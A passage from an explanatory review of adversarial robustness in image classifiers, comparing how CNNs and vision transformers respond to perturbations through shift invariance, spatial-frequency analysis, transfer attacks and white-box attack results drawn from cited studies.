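- The fully connected network's perturbation had one main stripe, in the centre.
- The ViT's perturbation consisted of square blocks, probably because of the division into patches.

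The patterns looked much the same under Carlini and Wagner's attack and under PGD with an L2 budget of 40. Benz and colleagues also measured the size of the perturbation with two smallest-change attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and a method called DDN:

| Network | L2 norm, Carlini and Wagner | L2 norm, DDN |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 12.55 | 17.36 |
| Fully connected | 25.06 | 25.39 |
| ViT | 27.82 | 59.99 |

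The CNN needed the smallest change under both attacks. The ViT's position relative to the fully connected network is less certain. DDN found a perturbation of 59.99 but missed one of 27.82, and a better search might find an even smaller one.

Benz and colleagues explain the repeated stripes by shift invariance, the tendency of a CNN to produce the same output wherever a feature appears. A faint horizontal stripe near the top of the image affects a CNN as much as one in the middle. The fully connected network was trained only on stripes in the centre, so stripes elsewhere do little to fool it.

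Repeating a stripe lets the attack succeed with a smaller L2 norm. Suppose the CNN adds up the evidence from all positions and the attack needs a total of T. One stripe of strength T has an L2 norm proportional to T. If the attack uses k separate stripes of strength T/k, the norm is proportional to √k × T/k, or T/√k. Four faint stripes would therefore have half the norm of one strong stripe.

Benz and colleagues call the link between shift invariance and the CNN's vulnerability "vague", and note that success rates mean little with only two images. They measured the norms, but their description of the patterns again relies on visual inspection.

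### How far the shift-invariance explanation reaches

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) gave the explanation in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* and proved it for an even simpler task with two images. One image has a white dot on a grey background and the other has a black dot. Each image has d pixels, where grey is 0, white is +1 and black is −1.

A linear classifier that has to recognise the dot in every position can separate the classes only by the sum of the pixel values, which is +1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. Subtracting 1/d from each of the d pixels brings the white dot's sum to zero, the boundary between the classes. This change has an L2 norm of √d × 1/d = 1/√d, or about 0.036 for a 28 by 28 pixel image. A classifier free to use the dot's position can rely on that pixel alone, so an attacker has to erase the dot, which takes a change with a norm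 of 1. Singla and colleagues extended the proof to an idealised, infinitely wide CNN and found that a real trained CNN behaved in nearly the same way.

They also varied shift invariance within one design. They trained CNNs on handwritten digits, keeping the number and size of filters the same but changing the amount of wrap-around padding at the image border. The network kept its label after a random shift 18% of the time with no padding and 98% of the time with the most padding. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to adversarial perturbations.

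The evidence for ViTs is weaker. When images were shifted, two ViTs kept the same label 83.5% and 78.1% of the time, compared with 87.2% and 88.3% for two ResNets. Singla and colleagues conjecture that this difference helps explain why the ViTs were more robust in their tests, but the gap is small and the models differ in many other ways.

Shift invariance can even go with greater robustness. Singla and colleagues built one artificial dataset from random patterns and another from sine and cosine waves, with 50 examples per class. On the random patterns, the average L2 change needed to fool a CNN was 0.033, compared with 0.113 for a fully connected network. On the waves, the CNN was harder to fool, at 0.272 compared with 0.129. A shifted wave is a mixture of the same sine and cosine, so shifts give the CNN no new patterns to handle. A shifted stripe or dot is a new pattern, so shift invariance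 should reduce robustness in the stripe and dot toy tasks. CNNs are not necessarily at as great a disadvantage on photographs.

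## Which spatial frequencies carry the attack?

One way to test whether perturbations for ResNets are finer-grained than those for ViTs is to measure their spatial frequency. This is the number of times a pattern repeats across the image, given in cycles per image. A slow fade from dark to light has a low frequency, and film grain has a high one. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest possible pattern alternates between light and dark at every pixel, so it repeats 112 times.

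Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and the discrete cosine transform (DCT) computes how much of each wave it contains. For one colour channel of a 224 by 224 image, the result is a grid of 50,176 coefficients, with the lowest frequencies in one corner. The inverse transform (IDCT) rebuilds the image. When the DCT is applied to a perturbation with the usual scaling, the squared coefficients add up to the square of the perturbation's L2 norm. This total is the perturbation's energy, and researchers can measure how much of it lies in each frequency band.

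They can also remove a band. A low-pass filter keeps the coarse waves and a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones. Shao and colleagues filter a finished PGD perturbation like this:

x_filtered = x + IDCT(M ⊙ DCT(x′ − x))

As before, x is the original image and x′ the perturbed one. M is a grid of ones and zeros that marks which coefficients to keep, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The original image stays unchanged.

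Studies of frequency measure different things: how much energy lies in a band, how many errors remain when only that band is kept, or how many errors a new disturbance in that band causes. For a linear classifier attacked within an L2 budget, the three measures would agree. The best perturbation is a multiple of the weights, δ = c·w, so a band with weights w_B holds energy c²‖w_B‖² and changes the score by c‖w_B‖². Both are proportional to ‖w_B‖², so a band with 80% of the energy causes 80% of the change in score.

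This guarantee does not hold for deep networks. Counting errors can also miss the effect of a single band. If a photograph scores +3 for "panda" and the low and high bands each lower the score by 2, neither band alone changes the label, but together they lower the score to −1 and change it.

### Filtered perturbations on ImageNet

Shao and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD on ImageNet models, filtered the perturbations and tested each model on 1,000 images. Their low-pass filter keeps the 32 by 32 lowest-frequency coefficients, up to about 16 cycles per image in each direction, and their high-pass filter keeps the 192 by 192 highest-frequency ones. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly at a perturbation budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels.

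| Model | No attack | Low band only | High band only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 50.2 | 47.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained on 940 million images | 81.2 | 71.6 | 2.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 60.0 | 6.7 |
| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features (hybrid) | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 |

Perturbations in the high band reduce the CNNs' accuracy to almost zero, while the ViTs still classify a third to a half of the images correctly. The ViTs have no such advantage in the low band, where ViT-L loses 29 percentage points of accuracy and ConvNeXt only 6.

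Comparing the two bands with each other is less safe, because the low-pass filter keeps 2% of the coefficients and the high-pass filter keeps 73%. A perturbation with its energy spread evenly across the coefficients would lose almost all of it in the low-pass test. The remaining 25% of coefficients, which include fine vertical stripes that don't vary from top to bottom, pass neither filter.

With no filter, accuracy fell to 0.9% for ViT-B and 0.4% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The high-frequency band alone therefore causes almost all of the ResNet's drop in accuracy. ViT-B still classifies a third of the images correctly when the perturbation is limited to that band, so the full perturbation must also act through lower frequencies.

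Filtering a finished perturbation tests only the one that PGD found. An attacker could instead restrict the search to one band from the start. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) did this for models that answer questions about images, with a budget of eight grey levels, and found that low-frequency and high-frequency attacks were both highly effective. A model may therefore still be vulnerable in a band that contributes little to an ordinary attack.

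Shao and colleagues suggest that ViTs learn fewer of the fine lines and edges that CNNs use. As evidence, they show pictures of first-block features, with clear edges for the CNNs and hardly any for ViT-B. However, they enlarged the ViT's input to 1,792 pixels, eight times the usual width, to get feature maps the same size as the CNNs'. This stretched every edge, and each 16-pixel patch covered only about two pixels' width of the picture at its usual size. The filtering results are therefore better evidence than these pictures.

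### What the hybrids show

The hybrid in the table, which has a ResNet in front of its transformer, was 8 points more accurate than the plain ViT-B on unperturbed images and was much more robust in the low band. But its accuracy in the high band dropped from 33.4% to 7.3%, close to a CNN's.

This comparison is fairly well controlled because both models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and both use self-attention. Attention evidently doesn't protect a model from fine-grained perturbations if convolutional layers process the pixels first, probably because the attack only has to corrupt the features that the ResNet passes on.

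Patches alone don't make a model resistant to high-frequency perturbations either. The MLP-Mixer has the same 16-pixel patches as ViT-B but no attention, and it is about as vulnerable in the high band as the CNNs. So is ConvNeXt, which has 4-pixel patches. Both were trained on ImageNet alone, so they also differ from the ViTs in training data, but more data did not help the ResNet-50 pre-trained on 940 million images. Resistance seems to need both a patch-based first layer and attention, though nobody has varied the two separately under one training recipe.

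T2T-ViT, which merges neighbouring patches step by step before its transformer blocks, shows the same weakness. Its accuracy in the high band is 3.1% for the 14-layer version and 8.2% for the 24-layer one. Shao and colleagues take the difference as a sign that a larger share of transformer blocks helps, but the deeper model also has almost three times as many parameters.

### Where the energy lies

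Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, appear to contradict these results. They computed DeepFool perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and mapped the energy of the DCT coefficients. The energy spread over almost the whole spectrum for ViT-B/16, but was concentrated at low frequencies for a ResNet-50 and for BiT, an enlarged ResNet pre-trained on more data. If CNNs are so sensitive to fine detail, we would expect their perturbations to be concentrated at high frequencies.

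A model isn't always most sensitive to the frequencies where its adversarial perturbations have most of their energy. In another experiment in the same paper, Paul and Chen added single waves, one frequency at a time, to 1,000 photographs and recorded the errors. The ResNet-50 did worst on high-frequency waves, even though its DeepFool perturbations had most of their energy at low frequencies. Across all the waves, the median error rate was 40.4% for the ResNet-50, 16.4% for BiT and 7.6% for ViT-L/16. BiT is also a CNN, so convolution itself can't explain the difference between it and the ResNet-50, which is about three-quarters of the gap between the ResNet-50 and the ViT. Paul and Chen mention larger training sets and wider layers as possible reasons.

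But findings also conflict directly on which frequencies hold most of a perturbation's energy. In *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels...*, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) measured the frequency below which half of the energy lies. Across a range of ImageNet models, this frequency was highest for CNNs, lower for hybrids and lowest for ViTs. Among the ViTs, it was lower for models with larger patches.

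Some of this disagreement may come from how the researchers display energy. High-frequency coefficients far outnumber low-frequency ones. Suppose each coefficient in the lowest 32 by 32 corner holds ten times as much energy as each of the others. That corner would look bright on a heat map but hold only 17% of the total energy. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages...*, added up the energy at each frequency over all orientations and found that it rose towards the high frequencies in every CNN they tested.

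This could explain why CNN energy looks low in one study and high in others, but not why the ranking of CNNs and ViTs reverses. The choice of attack may matter, since Paul and Chen used DeepFool and the other two teams relied mainly on PGD. The norm is probably not the reason, because Shao, Ren and colleagues got similar profiles from PGD under either norm and from FGSM. Running DeepFool and PGD on the same models, with one measure of energy, would settle the question. Until then, Caro and colleagues' ranking is better supported because it is based on a numerical measure and many models, while Paul and Chen used heat maps for three models.

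### Why small filters favour fine detail

Caro and colleagues explain the CNNs' high frequencies with the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis. A pattern confined to a small space must contain a wide range of frequencies, so a filter three pixels wide cannot respond only to gradual changes in brightness. They proved that in linear convolutional networks, smaller filters shift the energy of the learned weights towards high frequencies. In experiments on small greyscale photographs, the high-frequency share fell as they widened the filters from 3 to 32 pixels, and the effect was stronger in networks with three hidden layers than with one.

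They then tested whether the design affects what a network learns. They hid a faint signal for each class in the low, medium or high frequencies of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel-wide photographs in ten classes. Both the training and test images contained the signal, so a network that learned it could score far above its usual accuracy. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for three-layer linear networks.

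| Filters | No signal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, same weights everywhere | 42.5 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
| Small, separate weights at each position | 42.2 | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| As large as the image, same weights everywhere | 40.1 | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |

All three networks learned the coarse signal, but only the one with small, shared filters made full use of the fine signals. All three had the same data, so the difference must come from their design.

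A ViT's patch embedding is also a shared filter, but it is 16 pixels wide, which is consistent with the lower frequencies of ViT perturbations and the effect of patch size. Filter width isn't the whole explanation, because in Caro and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, models from the MLP-Mixer's family, which are built from fully connected layers, had about the same energy distribution as the hybrids.

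### Attacks on magnitude and phase

PGD changes pixel values directly. If it tends to find fine-grained perturbations, comparisons based on it may be unfair to CNNs. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, designed attacks that change an image's waves instead. The Fourier transform of an image X gives each wave a magnitude M, its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall:

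F{X} = M · e^(jφ)

where j is the square root of −1. Their magnitude attack multiplies each M by an adjustable factor, their phase attack adds an adjustable angle to each φ, and their pixel attack adds a perturbation in the ordinary way. All three minimise

λ · L2(X′, X) − CE(f(X′), y)

where X′ is the attacked image, CE the cross-entropy loss, f the model and y the correct label. A larger λ makes the attack keep closer to the original.

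The three attacks don't share a limit on perturbation size, so Kim and colleagues compared their success rates at equal image quality. They measured quality as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends only on the mean squared pixel change. A PSNR of 40 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel change of 2.6 grey levels, and 50 decibels to 0.8. Three other quality measures, including some designed to match human perception, gave similar results.

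The pixel attack was the strongest against two ResNets, while the phase attack was the strongest against two ViTs and Swin. At image qualities where most attacks succeeded, the transformers resisted the pixel attack at least as well as the ResNets but were more vulnerable to the magnitude and phase attacks. This pattern did not hold at image qualities above 45 to 50 decibels, where the ViTs were about as robust as the ResNets to magnitude and phase changes. The finding therefore applies to changes of roughly one grey level or more.

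DeiT-S, which was trained partly to imitate a CNN, behaved more like a ResNet. A version trained without the CNN was more vulnerable to the phase attack than to the pixel attack, like the other transformers. Training can evidently change which attack a model is more vulnerable to, even when its architecture stays the same.

The phase attack altered mainly high frequencies on the ResNet-50 and low frequencies on the transformers. Kim and colleagues also restricted the attack to one band. On the ResNet-50, changing only the highest band worked better than changing all frequencies. On ViT-B, changing only the highest band gave the weakest attack, and the unrestricted version gave the strongest.

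The ResNet result shows a limit of the method. An attack that may use every frequency can also use only the high ones, so with a perfect search it would do at least as well as an attack restricted to high frequencies. Similarly, the pixel attack can make any change to an image, so it could produce every image that the phase attack does, but its search misses some of the perturbations that the phase attack finds for transformers.

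The reason may be that turning a wave's phase by a small angle θ changes its coefficient by about M · θ, where M is the wave's magnitude. Photographs have much larger magnitudes at low frequencies, so the same angle changes coarse structure more than fine detail. The magnitude attack multiplies M, so it also changes low frequencies more. Shao and colleagues' ViTs had no advantage in that band, so the two studies appear to agree.

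Kim and colleagues offer another explanation. They followed the straight line from an image to its attacked copy and checked whether the model's internal features kept moving in one direction. In their examples from ViT-B and Swin, the features changed direction sharply under the pixel attack and hardly at all under the phase attack. This would make the pixel attack's gradients less reliable after the first step.

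Transformers also seem to depend more on phase when there is no attack. When Kim and colleagues combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another, ViT-B gave the class of the phase image 33.9% of the time and the ResNet-50 2.0%. Almost none of the predictions matched the magnitude image. ViT-B also kept 85.6% accuracy after they cut all magnitudes by 90%, but this test is less informative because scaling every wave equally just dims the picture.

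The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) attributes the weakness to self-attention's emphasis on global structure. Swin's results make that doubtful, because its attention works within local windows and it was still more vulnerable to magnitude and phase attacks than either ViT.

### Blurred images and smaller datasets

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) low-pass filtered whole images, which blurred the photograph along with the perturbation. They compared perturbed and unperturbed images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet at each level of blur. Most comparisons used 20 steps of PGD and a budget of eight grey levels.

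On CIFAR-10, the CNNs classified heavily blurred images with almost the same accuracy with or without a perturbation. As finer detail returned, accuracy on the perturbed images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. The transformers were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on perturbed images at low frequencies. Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that middle and high frequencies in the perturbation cause the errors in CNNs, while low and middle frequencies cause them in transformers. The pattern was the same for FGSM, AutoAttack, and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

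Blurring the whole image is a less precise test than filtering only the perturbation, because it also degrades the photograph. Chen, Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by combining the low frequencies of a perturbed image with the high frequencies of the original, and vice versa. The experiment confirmed the result for a standard ResNet-18, but they did not report the same experiment for a transformer.

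The CIFAR-10 frequency bands also differ from those in the ImageNet studies. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and can hold at most 16 cycles in each direction, so everything in it would fall in the band that Shao and colleagues call low. "High frequency" means fine relative to the pixels in both cases, but on CIFAR-10 it describes parts of an object that would look coarse in an ImageNet photograph. The two studies agree that transformers are relatively more exposed to coarse changes, but the boundary between coarse and fine is at a different frequency in each.

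Frequency content can also vary with the dataset. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found less high-frequency content in PGD perturbations for a standard ViT-B/16 on ImageNet than for a standard model on CIFAR-10. The budget was four grey levels on ImageNet and eight on CIFAR-10, so the dataset may not be the only cause.

### Does sensitivity to fine detail cause the vulnerability?

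Shao and colleagues argue that ViTs are robust partly because they rely less on high frequencies. Their evidence is a correlation across models that differ in many ways. Shao, Ren and colleagues tested a similar idea in CNNs by directly changing which frequencies the networks rely on.

CNNs trained to imitate brain activity recorded while people looked at photographs were more robust than ordinary CNNs. The gain in robustness rose with the share of perturbation energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image, a band that people depend on to recognise objects. The rank correlation was 0.98 for this band and 0.87 for energy below 3.5 cycles per image.

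The researchers then trained new CNNs to favour one band. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases of all the waves outside that band, so that only the chosen band reliably indicated the object. The perturbation spectra showed that the preference had shifted. Yet favouring the 28-to-56-cycle band made the networks less robust, and a stronger preference reduced robustness further. Favouring low frequencies improved robustness only slightly at best, even though it shifted the spectrum much further than the brain data had. Networks trained to favour both bands were also less robust than ordinary ones.

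A robust model can therefore have a particular frequency profile without that profile causing much of its robustness. The bias of ViTs towards low frequencies may likewise be a by-product of other things they learn. The comparable experiment, which would help test this, is to train ViTs to favour fine detail and then attack them.

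## Do perturbations made for one architecture fool the other?

If CNN perturbations rely on fine detail and ViT perturbations on coarser structure, each kind should work poorly on the other architecture. A transfer test checks this by perturbing images to fool one model, the source, and counting how often a second model, the target, misclassifies them.

The linear panda classifier from the FGSM example helps explain what the count measures. Its score fell by 5.9 at one grey level, and a drop of 3 was enough to change the label. Suppose a second linear classifier has weights of the same size and also gives the panda a score of +3, but its weights match the signs of the first model's at only a fraction p of the pixel values. The perturbation raises the second model's score wherever the signs differ, so the total drop is

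5.9 × (2p − 1)

For unrelated models, the signs match at about half the pixel values, so the effects cancel. Transfer is therefore evidence that two models respond to some of the same patterns. A larger perturbation budget reduces how much they must share. The signs must match at 75% of the pixel values to change the second model's label when the budget is one grey level, but only at 52% when it is 16.

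### Early results at one and 16 grey levels

Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested four pairs of models, each a ViT and a ResNet, with perturbations of one grey level, and concluded that perturbations rarely carry over between the architectures. The ViT perturbations had the larger effect in all four pairs. They lowered the ResNets' accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points, while the ResNet perturbations lowered the ViTs' accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6.

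Benz and colleagues limited perturbations to 16 grey levels and generated them with seven steps of I-FGSM, which is PGD started from the original image. The table shows the percentage of images that each target model misclassified, with results for unperturbed images in the top row.

| Source model | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Mixer-B/16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 16.3 | 7.0 |
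| ViT-B/16 | 100 | 84.7 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 31.7 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 33.9 | 25.3 | 100 | 40.8 | 32.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.7 | 13.6 | 28.4 | 80.6 | 100 |

Perturbations made for ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B on 17.7% of images, and those made for ViT-B fooled ResNet-50 on 31.7%. Between models of the same architecture family, the rates were above 80%.

The raw rates understate the asymmetry because they include mistakes the models make without any attack. Perturbations made for ResNet-50 raised ViT-B's error rate by 8.4 percentage points over its rate without an attack, while those made for ViT-B raised ResNet-50's by 24.7 points, about three times as much. Perturbations made for ResNet-50 raised the error rate of the larger ViT-L by only 2.9 points.

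### Why the two directions differ

Shao and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to frequency. They assume that fine-grained patterns are specific to the model that produced them and so transfer poorly. ViTs rely less on such patterns, so their perturbations should transfer better. The fine detail in a CNN's perturbation should also affect ViTs less.

Sensitivity to high frequencies can't fully explain how well perturbations transfer between models. The MLP-Mixer is almost as vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations as the CNNs are, yet in Benz and colleagues' test, ResNet-50's perturbations raised the Mixer's error rate by 14.6 points, and the Mixer's perturbations raised ResNet-50's by 25 points.

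The asymmetry also appears with attacks that use no gradients. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) tested two of these, RayS and Square Attack, and found that images made against ViTs fooled CNNs much more often than images made against CNNs fooled ViTs. The way gradients pass through each architecture therefore can't be the only cause. The paper suggests that these perturbations mostly disturb local features, which ViTs rely on less.

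Another possibility is that CNNs are easier to disturb whatever the source. Figures in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) allow a rough check. The attack had a budget of 16 grey levels and used momentum, which adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each new one to keep the steps in a steadier direction. The CNN ResNet-152 misclassified 44.7% of the images made with the transformer DeiT-B and 47.0% of those made with VGG-19, another CNN. The transformer ViT-L misclassified 57.5% of DeiT-B's images but only 12.8% of VGG-19's.

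The ResNet was about equally vulnerable to perturbations from either family, while the ViT resisted those from the CNN. A low transfer rate from CNNs to ViTs may therefore reflect ViTs' general robustness to small changes as well as a lack of shared features.

### Different features or a weak attack?

Naseer and colleagues argue that perturbations made on ViTs transfer poorly entirely because the attack is weak, not because the models' features are. An ordinary attack uses only the final class token, but a ViT updates this token in every block. Their method applies the model's classifier to the class token after each block and attacks all the resulting predictions together. The classifier labels almost no images correctly from the early blocks' tokens, so a second version adds small trained modules that make these tokens more useful to it.

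The table shows how often perturbations from DeiT-B then fooled ResNet-152, in per cent.

| Basic attack | Final token only | All blocks | All blocks, with trained modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 25.6 | 32.8 | 49.1 |
| Momentum | 44.7 | 54.3 | 70.2 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 59.1 | 78.4 | 84.9 |

The "all blocks" column is the best evidence for their view, because the attack changes while the model's weights stay the same. The model must already have contained features that the ordinary attack did not exploit. The last column is harder to interpret because each module added to the ViT contains a convolutional block trained on ImageNet, and some of the extra transfer to a ResNet could come from those convolutions.

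*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) also improved transfer to CNNs by ignoring the gradients through attention and changing only some of the patches at each step. It concludes that the two architectures are "not as different as one might suspect". But because the attack ignores attention's gradients, it can't show much about whether attention itself learns what a CNN learns.

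How the source model is trained also affects transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) argues that data augmentation, or training on altered copies of images, can raise a source model's accuracy while making its perturbations transfer less well. In tests on three commercial image-recognition services, perturbations transferred better when the source model had been trained to resist small perturbations, but worse when it had been trained to resist large ones.

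Both sides of the dispute can be partly right. Better attacks find perturbations that fool both architectures. But plain PGD on a ViT mostly finds perturbations that don't fool CNNs, so the patterns that most easily fool a ViT may differ from those that most easily fool a CNN.

### How far newer attacks have closed the gap

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested over a hundred transfer attacks under the same settings, with 1,000 images and a perturbation limit of 16 grey levels. The table gives the percentage success rates of five attacks that used ResNet-50 as the source model.

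| Attack | ViT | Swin | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 7.5 | 15.7 | 36.5 |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 14.5 | 28.1 | 57.9 |
| Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) | 31.9 | 53.5 | 70.8 |
| MEF | 68.4 | 88.3 | 95.3 |
| OPS | 90.6 | 96.3 | 98.8 |

The 7.5% in the first row may not reflect any transfer, since Benz and colleagues' ViT-B misclassified 9.3% of unperturbed images in a similar test set. MEF searches for perturbations that remain effective when slightly altered, so they depend less on the source model's exact weights. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image. Its success rate against the ViT was only about eight percentage points lower than against VGG-16.

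In the other direction, Naseer and colleagues' method fooled ResNet-50 on 48.9% of images. The best attack from a ViT, LL2S, reached 76.8% by randomly varying parts of the ViT during the attack. OPS reached 90.6% from ResNet-50 to the ViT, but the two methods differ and may use different amounts of computation, so this gap doesn't show that the asymmetry has reversed. Wang and colleagues warn that many recent attacks transfer better because they compute far more gradients, and they recommend that researchers report how much computation an attack uses.

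Perturbations made on a ViT still transferred better in a comparison that used the same method in both directions. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested CDA, an attack that trains a second network to generate perturbations, with changes of up to ten grey levels. With ResNet-152 as the source, CDA fooled the transformers Swin-B and PiT-B on 11.8% and 5.9% of images. With ViT-B/16 as the source, it fooled the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on 74.3% and 92.8%.

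Wu and colleagues' own attack uses a generator to make perturbations that disrupt the features of two self-supervised ViTs. It fooled ResNet-50 on 81.7% of images, compared with 32.3% for a momentum attack on a supervised ViT. They attribute this to the richer features of self-supervised models, but CDA, which also uses a generator, had already reached 74.3% with a supervised ViT. Most of the gap between 32.3% and 81.7% could therefore be due to the generator. The 2026 benchmark measured a lower rate of 68.0% for their attack.

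### Large changes that leave the label intact

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied the reverse of an ordinary attack. The attack changes an image at least by a set amount while keeping the model's original, correct label:

minimise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε

In Borji's study, ε is the smallest change allowed instead of the largest. Borji used CIFAR-10 photographs, two CNNs and a small ViT with patches 4 pixels wide. At a minimum distance of 12, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, pixels typically change by 55 grey levels or more, and the object often disappears into coloured noise.

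Borji counts transfer as successful when another model also keeps the correct label. The table gives the percentage of images on which this happened at a distance of 12.

| Source model | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| VGG-11 | 23 | 100 | 22 |
| ViT | 13 | 16 | 100 |

Images made with the ViT transferred worst. The CNNs classified about 15% of them correctly, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. This does not contradict the finding that ViT perturbations transfer better than CNN ones, because an ordinary transfer test counts misclassifications as successes. By that measure, the ViT-made images had a very high success rate of about 85%.

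The result doesn't confirm the earlier asymmetry either, because random noise lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by almost the same amount as the ViT's perturbations. At a distance of 5, ResNet-18 correctly labelled 14% of the ViT-made images and 11% of images with equally large random noise. VGG-11 correctly labelled 80% of the images made with ResNet-18 and 20% of those with random noise. ResNet-18's images evidently preserved something that another CNN could use, while the ViT's preserved very little.

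This is weak evidence about ViTs in general. Borji tested only one ViT, which had 1.8 million parameters and 83.2% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for ResNet-18. Images made for VGG-11 also transferred poorly, and the two CNNs, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, differed from each other more than VGG-11 differed from the ViT.

### What transfer can show about shared features

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet models, with accuracies between 79% and 83%, by how well attacks transferred between them. For each pair, they took images that both models classified correctly, used PGD to perturb them by up to eight grey levels, and averaged the rates at which perturbations made for each model fooled the other. Their similarity score is the logarithm of that average percentage. Using only correctly classified images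 keeps errors on unperturbed images from counting as successful attacks, but averaging hides any difference between the two directions of transfer.

Transfer scores were 4.23 between ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting weights, 3.27 between ResNet-50s with different training methods, and 2.73 on average across all 69 architectures. If the scores use natural logarithms, they correspond to success rates of about 69%, 26% and 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than training. But changing the training method alone removed most of the transfer between ResNet-50s, and the 69 architectures also differed in training, so the difference between 69% and 15% overstates the effect of architecture.

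The type of architecture predicted similarity best, but the input layer mattered about as much as whether a model had attention. When Hwang and colleagues grouped the models by similarity, ConvNeXt was grouped with Swin, which also uses 4-pixel patches, and not with the ResNets. A small ViT was grouped with two attention-free models that also use 16-pixel patches. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) also found that patch size affected transfer between transformers more than model size did. Some of what looks like a difference between convolution and attention may therefore come from how each model first divides the image.

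Perturbations can transfer well between two models that represent images differently. As the linear example illustrates, a small overlap in sensitivity can be enough for transfer when the perturbation size is 16 grey levels. The target model may also misclassify a panda because the perturbation obscures it, even if the model detects no gibbon features.

Targeted attacks are a better test of shared features, because the attacked model would give the chosen label by chance on only about one image in 1,000. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the success rate of OPS perturbations made for ResNet-50 and tested on the ViT fell from 90.6% to 13.0% when they had to produce a chosen label. The best targeted attack, L2T, which learns how to transform the image at each step, reached 41.5%. This is far above chance, so ResNet-50 and the ViT must share some features that count as evidence for particular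 classes.

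## Is either architecture harder to fool?

Perturbations made on CNNs fool ViTs less often than perturbations made on ViTs fool CNNs, perhaps because ViTs are harder to fool in general. White-box attacks test this more directly because they compute perturbations for each model using its own weights. The comparison here is between models with standard training, which uses no perturbed images.

### The early case for transformers

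In 2021, Benz and colleagues attacked ViTs, CNNs and MLP-Mixers with 20 steps of PGD at several budgets. The table gives the percentage of images each model misclassified, with budgets in grey levels.

| Model | No attack | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 9.3 | 22.6 | 63.6 | 86.5 | 97.5 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 14.4 | 29.2 | 68.3 | 87.1 | 96.8 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 13.8 | 29.5 | 63.4 | 82.0 | 96.2 |
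| ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 35.8 | 86.3 | 97.9 | 99.5 |

At 0.3 grey levels, the attack succeeded on 63.6% of images for ViT-B and 86.3% for ResNet-50. At one grey level, it succeeded on nearly all images for both. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools a model, needed a perturbation about a quarter larger for ViT-B than for ResNet-50 (average L2 norms of 0.468 and 0.371). DeepFool, another smallest-change attack, needed one about 50% larger for ViT-B.

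Most of this gap occurs with changes smaller than half a grey level, which rounding to an ordinary image file would erase. The gap is evidence about how the models respond to small changes, but it offers little practical protection.

Benz and colleagues remark that the order reverses for some models at the smallest budget, 0.1 grey levels. A larger Mixer, for example, misclassified 41.1% of images, compared with 35.8% for ResNet-50. But that Mixer already misclassified 20% of images without an attack. The attack added 21 percentage points to the Mixer's error rate and 29 to the ResNet's, so the reversal disappears when only the added errors are counted.

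The ViTs also did better against attacks that only query the model. The Boundary Attack uses only the model's predicted label, and tries to shrink a perturbation that already fools the model. On 100 images, the final perturbations had an average L2 norm of 3.98 for ViT-B and 1.74 for ResNet-50. Gradient-based attacks succeeded with norms below 0.5, so part of this gap is probably due to the Boundary Attack searching poorly on ViTs.

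Shao and colleagues also found ViTs more robust, but their results depended heavily on the attack. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level.

| Model | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 |
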